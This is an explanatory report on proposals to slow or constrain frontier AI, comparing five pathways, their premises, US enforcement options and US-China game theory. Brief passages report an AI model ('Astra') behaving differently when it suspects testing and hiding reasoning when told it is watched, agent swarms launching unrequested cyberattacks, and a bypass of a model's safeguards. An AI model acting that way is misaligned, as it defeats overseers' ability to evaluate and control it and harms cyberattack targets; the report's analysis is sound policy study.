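# Assumptions Behind Slowed or Constrained AI Development

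## What constrained AI pathways are and what they assume

A constrained AI pathway is a proposed future in which people deliberately limit the pace, kind or scale of AI development. The mildest pathways direct funding toward defensive technologies, while the strictest use an international treaty to ban the training of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. Most supporters worry that AI is becoming more powerful faster than people are learning to control it, and many also worry about misuse, lost jobs and the concentration of power. Critics reply that limits would be unenforceable, would let less careful countries take the lead, or would deprive the world of medicines and economic growth it badly needs. Much of this dispute is about premises, the things that must be true about governments, technology, economics and values for a given pathway to work as intended.

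### Basic concepts

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Building one takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. Engineers measure compute in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. They often count chips in H100-equivalents, based on Nvidia's widely used H100 data-centre chip.

Compute is central to the stricter proposals because inspectors can find it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI chips are expensive and specialized, and that frontier work takes thousands of them. But algorithmic progress also raises capability, because better methods need less compute to reach the same result. The paper cites an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability have fallen by a factor of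 three each year. At that rate, a training run one hundredth the size of today's would match today's result in a little over four years.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. It is a step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Scher and colleagues define as human-level performance across all cognitive domains. The short route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. Each generation does more of the research, so the next one arrives sooner. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that this process was starting across the industry and that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote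 that models had gone in four years from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The fear is that this process will move faster than alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them.

The idea of deliberately slowing AI predates this acceleration. In her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*, Katja Grace argued that people who feared the technology had been too quick to dismiss slowing it down. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behavior from them, but he thinks this is no longer true of today's models.

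### Five pathways

The loosest constraint is d/acc, short for decentralized, democratic and defensive acceleration, a term that Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced in 2023. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers developed it into one of two scenarios that the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, published in August 2025. D/acc aims to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones, without directly capping models. The scenario's examples include small power grids that earn money in normal times and disconnect to keep running when the main grid fails. D/acc relies on incentives, local initiative and better tools for coordination rather than enforcement by a central authority. It has no end date, since there is no ban to lift, but it would end if defense fell behind, which Scher and colleagues expect to happen.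 They argue that some AI-enabled weapons, perhaps biological ones, may be cheap to use and infeasible to defend against. Even where defense wins in the long run, they expect a period when AI can attack critical systems before anyone has hardened them.

Tool AI limits the kind of system that anyone may build. Foresight's second scenario describes powerful but controllable systems with limited agency. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who was consulted for the scenario, gives a more exact version in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*. He sorts AI by autonomy, generality and capability. Systems with just one of these properties pose the fewest problems (an auction-bidding bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo is highly capable). Systems with two require major efforts to manage, and those with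 all three, full AGI and superintelligence, are off limits. Developers of permitted systems that act autonomously must quantify the probability of failure and justify their figure. Governments would enforce the limits through compute caps and security mechanisms built into chips. Aguirre would keep the limit until people can build AGI in a guaranteed safe way, and he expects the world to lose surprisingly little by waiting. Support for Tool AI may depend on the limit being temporary. In the discussion under Foresight's launch post, a project member wrote that people saw Tool AI as a great solution but mostly an interim one, and that reactions might have been very different if the question had been about locking it in forever.

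Pacing by law would slow frontier development enough for safety work to keep up, without stopping it. Amodei's September essay set out three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each frontier company, then common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law to make much of this binding. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists its main parts, including government authority to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a powerful new model to help build its successor. The plan has no end date. Companies would move forward as they met safety thresholds, and Amodei hopes to gain a year or two in all before models reach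 critical levels of capability. The arrangement could end early, however, because it must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports this condition alongside Amodei's support for restricting chip exports. Amodei calls an outright pause both infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders disagree, and have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently.

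A verified slowdown is an agreement between states to slow frontier AI, with checks that each side complies. The most detailed example is Plan A, from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in July 2026. They call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In their scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The Japanese outlet ITmedia describes the stages in *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. First, work on new models stops while existing ones keep running. From 2030 to 2035, AI is used more widely, but its abilities are capped at the level of top human experts. The cap stays in place until 2039 while alignment research matures, and it loosens from 2040 if the safety checks succeed.

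The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, explains how the plan would be enforced in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down existing chips, and move nearly all of them into data centers that the other side's auditors can inspect. Ordinary companies keep training and selling models there, under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. Secret AI development in breach of the deal (a "covert project") or a political breakdown could end the slowdown early, so the plan aims to finish within a decade or two. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the story reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which world leaders suddenly set self-interest aside.

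A halt, the most restrictive pathway, bans the training of more capable general AI until it is safe to resume. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a treaty for one in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a 2025 model that anyone can download, took about five times the upper limit to train. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, roughly $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices, would have to sit in a monitored facility. Because developers could use better algorithms to get around a cap on compute, the treaty would also ban research that advances general AI. Existing models and narrow uses such as self-driving cars would stay legal. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and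 could escalate to disrupting a violator's project. The halt might last decades. The conditions for lifting it could include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an expert consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. It could collapse sooner if a country outside the agreement, or a covert project inside it, came close to superintelligence, since leaders might then prefer to abandon the treaty and build it themselves. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist, and offer a staged version that could start with transparency measures.

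Plan A and the halt both require a deal between the US and China, but they differ on who does the safety research. Under Plan A, huge numbers of AIs at the level of top human experts do most of it, inside data centers designed to keep them from escaping. Scher and colleagues consider a plan that relies on automated alignment research an irresponsible gamble. They argue that early AGIs may not be controllable and, even if they are, may not be able to solve alignment quickly.

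### Nine premises

Such proposals do not always state their assumptions, and they state political ones least often. One reader, commenting under the AI Futures Project's launch post, admired the detail of Plan A but noticed two large political assumptions that it left implicit. One was that American leaders would adopt the AI safety community's view of the world by 2028. The other was that the government would leave the AI companies in private hands even though it had both the motive and the legal power to take them over. The five pathways depend mainly on nine premises.

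1. A government can bind its own AI companies. It has to pass rules and then make them stick against rich and fast-moving firms. In the United States legislation has largely stalled, though that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January, as Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports.
2. Rival governments would agree to limits, even though each would like the other to slow down alone.
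3. Each side could check that the other complies. Plan A and the halt both assume that the parties do not trust each other at all.
4. The limits would last long enough, in spite of political change, covert projects and algorithmic progress.
5. The time gained would make AI safer. Delay does nothing for safety unless people use it to solve problems that they would otherwise have left unsolved.
6. Innovation would survive. Researchers and investors would keep producing useful technology under the limits instead of giving up or moving elsewhere.
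7. Restricted AI would still deliver most of the benefits that people hope to get from AGI.
8. The growth given up is worth the lower risk of catastrophe. This is partly an estimate and partly a judgment about how much present people owe to future ones.
9. Societies would accept the price. A policy can be worth its cost and still lose an election.

The pathways vary widely in how much they depend on each premise. In the table, "yes" means the pathway would fail in its main purpose if the premise were false, and "partly" means it would be weaker or would work only for a while. The gradings are based on how each pathway operates, and its proponents might dispute some of them.

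| Premise | d/acc | Tool AI | Pacing by law | Verified slowdown | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government can bind its own companies | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rivals would agree | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Compliance can be checked | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Limits last | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| The time gained makes AI safer | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
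| Innovation survives | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Restricted AI delivers most of the benefits | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| The growth given up is worth it | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Societies accept the price | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Agreement between rivals is the most debatable row. Aguirre argues that a race to AGI between the United States and China only determines "which nation superintelligence gets first", so a country would do well to stay out of it whatever the other does. This is a reason for a country to adopt Tool AI even without an agreement, but doing so wouldn't protect it if the other country built a superintelligence anyway. The entry is therefore "partly" rather than "no".

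A lead over China makes pacing possible without China's agreement, but only while the lead lasts. Scher and colleagues put the lead at around six months in 2025, and Amodei hopes for a year or two of pacing. Unless export controls lengthen the lead considerably, pacing for that long would need some kind of understanding with China.

The pathways also differ on economic growth more than their shared label suggests. Plan A predicts an economic boom under its ceiling, so it does not treat the ceiling as much of a sacrifice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt forgoes beneficial capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

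### Why the number of premises matters

Suppose that a pathway needed all nine premises to be true, and that each had a 90% chance of being true, independent of the others. The chance that all nine were true would be 0.9^9, or about 39%, so the pathway would be more likely than not to fail even though each premise was likely to hold. If each premise had a 95% chance, the combined chance would rise to 63%; at 70% each, it would fall to 4%. A 90% chance is generous for some premises, such as an agreement between two governments that do not trust each other.

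When a proposal is presented as a story, vivid detail makes the chain of events seem more likely, even though each added event makes it less likely. The AI Futures Project tries to address this problem with what it calls scenario scrutiny, which involves writing a detailed, plausible scenario in which the policy succeeds and noting where that is hard to do. This can expose weak steps in the chain, but it cannot show how probable the whole chain is.

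But 39% is close to meaningless as an estimate for any actual pathway. One reason is that the premises are not independent. Several share causes, so they would become true or false together. Amodei says that one of the two things that changed his mind about pacing was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. A worse incident might make a law easier to pass, a rival more willing to talk and voters more willing to pay, all at the same time. As a made-up example, such a shock could have a 50% chance of happening, with each premise 98% likely if it happens and 82% likely if it doesn't. Each premise would still have a 90% chance overall, but all nine would hold together about 50% of the time rather than 39%.

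One premise can also make another less likely. If innovation thrives under the limits, some of it will probably go into algorithms that need less compute, which would make the limits harder to maintain. The reader who commented on Plan A saw another conflict. The plan requires the technology to stay in private hands, but the reader thought a government frightened enough of superintelligence to sign a deal with China would be very unlikely to leave it there. If nine premises each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all nine hold can in principle be anywhere from 10%, if no two ever fail together, to 90%, if they only fail together. Multiplying the nine figures therefore doesn't give a reliable estimate until someone has worked out how the premises affect one another.

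None of the five pathways needs all nine assumptions. For comparison, suppose again that each assumption has an independent 90% chance of holding, and count only those marked "yes" in the table for each pathway. The chance that all of them hold is then 48% for the halt, 53% for the verified slowdown, 59% for Tool AI, 81% for pacing by law and 90% for d/acc. Pacing and d/acc need fewer assumptions largely because they would prevent less, and neither stops anyone from building superintelligence, so these percentages should not be read as a ranking.

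The multiplication also treats a plan as either working or failing, but most of these premises can fail by degrees, and the effect of a false premise depends on how much of the plan still works without it. Plan A allows for some hidden chips on each side. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt of indefinite length, grant that five years might reduce the risk substantially, and Amodei believes that even one or two well-spent years would reduce it greatly. Some partial failures, however, could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried. A slowdown that binds only the cautious lets everyone else take the lead. One that collapses halfway may leave a compute overhang, a stock of chips that accumulated without being used for frontier work and would speed up the race once it resumed.

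Unconstrained AI development also rests on assumptions, and the same arithmetic applies to them. It assumes that companies can work out how to control superintelligence while competing to build it, and that whoever builds it first will use the power well. The AI Futures Project doubts both assumptions and asks critics to compare Plan A with other existing plans rather than with an imagined one that requires no hard choices.

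## Whether a government can bind its own AI companies

Four of the five pathways fail if a government cannot make its own AI companies obey. Two of those four rest on treaties, but a state that signs a treaty still has to enforce it at home. A domestic limit works in steps, starting with a trigger such as the size of a training run. The company then assesses its model's risks, outsiders test the model, an official decides whether the company may proceed, and the company faces a penalty if it ignores the decision. A company that evades any one step escapes the limit. In late 2026, most of these steps existed in the United States only in draft bills or as improvised executive action.

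### From trigger to penalty

Compute is the most familiar trigger. Amodei's June plan, as *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) summarizes it, would require outside testing for models above a compute threshold. This is easy to apply because a company knows how large a training run will be before it starts. But the threshold becomes outdated quickly as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then after two years a run one ninth the size of the threshold would produce the kind of model the threshold was meant to catch. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also point out, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, that a count of training operations misses the software around a model and the compute used to run it, which are increasingly the sources of capability.

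Some proposals would regulate large developers instead of particular models. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, takes a similar approach. Its strictest tier covers companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. A company can't avoid this kind of threshold by improving its algorithms. But a small lab that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model would not be covered.

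The first of the five principles that Amodei set out on November 30 would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it (Hot Air, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026). The timing matters because recursive self-improvement happens inside the company, possibly months before a customer sees the model. The blogger thezvi supports the requirement in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but doubts that anyone could specify a report that a reluctant company would find hard to game. Thezvi notes that Anthropic itself wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53, California's AI safety law, and keeps a separate one as its working policy.

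The Frontier Act tries to deal with gaming through outside review. Auditors would check each year that large developers follow their own published safety frameworks. For the very largest developers, a licensed organization would also judge whether the framework would be adequate if followed. Judging adequacy is much harder than checking compliance, and the science may not be advanced enough for it. In an essay reported by Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become.

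*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behavior in tests proved little. When researchers told Astra that someone was reading its reasoning log, it wrote much less there. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it.

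A testing law therefore has to settle what happens when the tests are inconclusive. In his June essay, Amodei proposes blocking or reversing the release of a model that does "not meet high standards of safety" (quoted in Turan, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, 2026). This would put the burden of proof on the company, and Astra would probably have failed. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (as reported in WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The government would then have to prove the risk, and Astra would probably have gone ahead.

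Testers also need access. Amodei's third principle would make embedded evaluators compulsory, like the supervisors who sometimes work alongside bank staff. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September and OpenAI followed, but thezvi reports that neither has given them everything an employee would see, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. There may also be too few testers. Amuse on X imagines a market in which only three firms qualify and each appointment takes nine months, so the shortage has the effect of a ban. The Frontier Act would have the Government Accountability Office check the assessor market for such bottlenecks every year.

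The proposals differ on who may block a model. Amodei would let the government stop training and internal use as well as release, after a defined administrative process. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with congressional offices this autumn was more cautious. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. Going to court protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it takes time, which matters a lot if a model can be copied. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (the numbers that training produces).

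The Constitution may also limit blocking. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. A halt would face a harder test than pacing because it also bans research, and the First Amendment clearly protects publishing research.

The Frontier Act allows civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic's stock market debut valued it at well over a trillion dollars, so only an enormous fine would change its behavior, and the threat of suspension or prosecution probably matters more. Amodei also wants to keep ordinary liability, so that a company following the safety law can still owe damages for harm it carelessly causes. Liability alone is a poor deterrent to catastrophe because a company can't pay more than it owns.

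### Licensing without a licensing law

In the summer of 2026, the federal government blocked frontier models without any such law. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. An earlier version had allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The order stated that it did not create mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the order could not lawfully have created it, because the order cited no statute authorizing mandatory licensing and Congress had passed none.

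Ten days later the Commerce Department turned to export controls, ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts that Anthropic had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. Anthropic objected that other available models could already do what the researchers had demonstrated. Access to Fable 5 returned after 19 days, under a privately negotiated agreement that restricted Mythos 5 to approved American organizations.

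On June 26 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received approval for a broad launch on July 8. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the arrangement as voluntary "in name only". Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June. The White House finished its AI model evaluation framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

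This is good evidence that Washington can bind an AI company, since Anthropic disagreed with the order and still complied within hours. It is much weaker evidence that Washington can slow AI development. The order restricted who could use two finished models, but it did not limit training or stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models to help build the next ones. Such measures also may not last, since the Atlantic Council notes that a later administration can undo executive action as easily as this one took it.

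This discretion can also be abused. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, and that a safety condition could turn into a condition on what models may say. The Center for American Progress imagines the government secretly approving one political party for early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing the other. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests borrowing from the export rules for encryption. For decades, those rules published the key lengths that triggered a review, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. With similar rules, AI developers would know when a review applied to them and how long it could take. The Center for American Progress would add judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

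### How far companies restrain themselves

The administration's answer to the summer's safety failures was self-regulation. On September 29, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document commits each company to four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

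1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

Trump described the Accord as "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports. The Accord names no common auditor and no standard testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Its text allows the measures to be made law later. Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, according to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI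 "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Next to the two main legislative plans, the Accord lacks the last two steps of the chain.

| Step | White House Accord | Frontier Act | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Company has signed | Company's revenue and AI spending | New frontier model |
| Risk assessment | Internal controls and checks | Published safety framework | Assessment before training or internal use |
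| Outside testing | External auditor, no common standard | Annual audits, plus licensed assessors for the largest companies | Government or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators |
| Power to block | None | Commerce secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | Government, for unacceptable risk |
| Penalties | None | Civil or criminal | Existing liability stays in force |

Without those steps, everything depends on whether companies hold back when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. Their record is mixed. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argued that companies' early safety commitments were first drafts, published quickly so that experience could improve them. That partly defends such reversals, since it is reasonable to revise the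 details of a testing procedure. But a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing hurts the company, and a company that can revise the promise at will hasn't bound itself. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI built an exception into its 2025 safety framework, which lets the company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Companies do sometimes slow down even when it sets them back significantly. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to research more capable successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With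 A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Counting weeks may understate the progress Anthropic is giving up. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that the evaluation group METR found that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. At that rate, six weeks now brings about as much progress as twelve weeks did earlier.

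Outsiders cannot check most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic decides for itself when its security is good enough. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. The blog does accept that some delay took place, because Anthropic had already disclosed one in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk under securities law. That risk makes the delay the most credible part of the company's voluntary restraint.

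One company's delay also does little to slow the field. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Amodei hopes that good practice will spread anyway, because talented people prefer to work at responsible companies and rivals have to compete for them. OpenAI copied the commitment on embedded evaluators, which suggests that this sometimes works. Delay is less likely to spread this way, because a company that waits gives its rivals customers, investors and a better reputation.

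### Whether rules would protect the public or the incumbents

Sacks, by contrast, told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to "go ahead" with slowing down, in a September post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He argued that their two companies have a duopoly at the frontier and can slow it whenever they like, and that their request for a law is a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests.

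The argument here depends heavily on the duopoly claim, which is hard to reconcile with Google's autumn releases. Even if the claim were true, neither company could safely slow down alone, and they would risk breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow down together. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Sacks calls that asking permission to form a cartel. But if companies can't agree among themselves and lose ground by acting alone, the obvious remaining option is a law that covers all of them.

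Sacks also objects to how such a law would work. In August he compared pre-release testing to a "DMV for AI", with models waiting in a queue while China moves ahead, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Delaying harmless products is a real drawback, and deadlines for reviewers would reduce it. For frontier models, though, supporters of pacing want some delay. Improving the testing process won't settle this part of the dispute, because it is about whether slowing down is a good idea.

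The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* questions the independence of evaluators, noting that METR, which Amodei has named as a suitable evaluator, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. That foundation's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic is also paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These ties are a good reason not to let companies choose their own evaluators, as they do under the voluntary Accord. They are a weaker reason to oppose legislation, because the Frontier Act would have the government license assessors and includes rules on conflicts of interest.

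The American Conservative expects heavy rules to stifle young companies that cannot afford to comply. The Frontier Act's spending thresholds address much of this concern, since no start-up spends $10 billion in three years. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that if the rules apply only to labs that can afford large legal teams, those labs will end up writing them. Le Pogam also complains that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. That worry is fair, but it applies at least as much to the present system, in which officials have already used such a power under criteria that nobody outside can read.

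Anthropic's lobbying gives some support to the suspicion of capture. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of Amodei's November essay. But he says the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have promoted would override some state AI laws and let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft left out things the company would like to see in law, and that any override of state law should be narrow. Amodei has since written that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. Bullock proposes testing Anthropic by writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

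### Whether pacing is too weak

Other critics think Amodei's plan would leave the dangerous part of AI development largely unaffected. Its fourth principle would limit the speed of self-improvement through the wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Amodei compares this limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

A 60- or 90-day wait slows development more when models take less time to build. If a new model takes six months to build and the wait adds its full length to the cycle, the cycle grows to eight or nine months, a modest slowdown. If AI cut the building time to one month, the same wait would triple or quadruple the cycle, to three or four months. However fast the research became, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. Anthropic's own 14-day rule would allow up to 26.

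But the rule limits only the number of generations, so each one could still be much better than the last. Companies could also keep using their older models for research during the wait. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, argues that the proposed waits are too short and that progress could still accelerate dramatically. The fifth principle is meant to cover this gap by making companies meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further. Those thresholds again depend on measurement, and Westover and Sheffield expect dangerous development to continue "with a stamp of approval". They fear regulatory capture as much as Sacks does, but they think it would make the rules too loose rather than too strict.

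A government would also have trouble defining which research to restrict. Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, supports laws that keep humans in control of AI development. But researchers have long used AI to improve AI, and the author worries that rules against self-improvement will catch this ordinary work too. A rule narrow enough to avoid slowing low-risk research would be easy to get around.

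Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks AI developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply later (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). On this view, a modest law is worth having partly because it builds the capacity for a stricter one.

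Sanders argues that a driver racing toward a cliff should brake, not just ease off the gas, Common Dreams reports. His bill with Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. The ban depends on a definition of superintelligence, so it may not be simpler than pacing. According to a summary of the bill, the definition covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", along with systems capable enough to dominate humans. The first part would include AGI as well as superintelligence. Both parts describe what a finished model can do, which nobody can know for certain until someone has trained it. To stop such a system from being built, regulators would need an earlier warning sign, such as compute or spending, and inspectors to look for it. The temporary pause avoids some of this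 difficulty because it doesn't depend on identifying superintelligence, so it might constrain companies more than the permanent ban would in the near term.

Either bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In September Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

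## Whether rival governments would agree to limits

American law does not bind Chinese developers, who could catch up and pull ahead if the United States slowed only its own companies. This is the most common objection to slowing down. Whether both governments would agree to limits depends on what each expects to gain from racing and what it thinks the other will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, has two standard ways of describing the problem, and they lead to opposite conclusions.

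### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two states each choose between racing to superintelligence and holding back. Which game they are playing depends on how each ranks the four possible outcomes. In the table, higher numbers are better for the state making the choice. The numbers for the prisoner's dilemma are made up, and those for the stag hunt come from Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024).

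| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 5 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

Critics of a slowdown usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In this game, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing gives a payoff of 5 instead of 3, and if the rival races, racing gives 1 instead of 0. So both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking the promise. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organization RAND, applies the game to AGI.

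The stag hunt is named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either could catch a hare alone. Each state does best by doing what it expects its rival to do, which means holding back if the rival will hold back (a payoff of 10 rather than 2) and racing if the rival will race (1 rather than 0). Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on what each side believes about the other. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma.

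With their numbers, holding back is the better bet for a state as long as the chance that its rival also holds back is above about 11%. This is why they think even inspections that are far from perfect could support a deal. But the result is very sensitive to the bottom row of the table. If being the only one to hold back scored −50 instead of 0, a state would have to be about 86% sure that its rival would hold back too. A defense ministry could well think −50 more realistic for a technology that might put its country at a rival's mercy.

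### When holding back beats racing alone

The two games differ in a single comparison, which is whether a state would rather race alone or have both sides hold back. A simple example shows how the risk of catastrophe affects the answer. Suppose that a state racing alone wins everything, worth 1, unless the race ends in catastrophe, worth 0, which happens with probability p₁. Racing alone is then worth 1 − p₁ on average. A deal gives each side a share s of the prize and leaves a smaller risk p₀, so it is worth s(1 − p₀). Holding back beats racing alone when

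p₁ > 1 − s(1 − p₀)

Suppose the deal leaves a 5% risk of catastrophe. If each side gets half the prize, the threshold is 1 − 0.5 × 0.95, or 52.5%, so a government would prefer the deal only if it thought a race was more likely than not to end in catastrophe. If each side gets 0.8 of the prize, the threshold falls to 24%. The shares can add up to more than 1 because a medicine is no less useful to one country when another has it too, but military dominance can't be shared this way. Leaders who see AI mainly as a source of cures and growth should therefore accept a deal at a much lower risk of catastrophe from racing than leaders who see it mainly as a weapon.

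The example treats catastrophe as no worse than ending up with nothing. If catastrophe is as far below nothing as winning is above it (−1 instead of 0), the thresholds drop to about 29% and 14.5%. The example also assumes that nobody cheats, that the rival stands still while the other side races, and that each country decides as one person, without competing pressures from elections or companies. Even a government well above the threshold is in a stag hunt, so it will still race if it expects its rival to.

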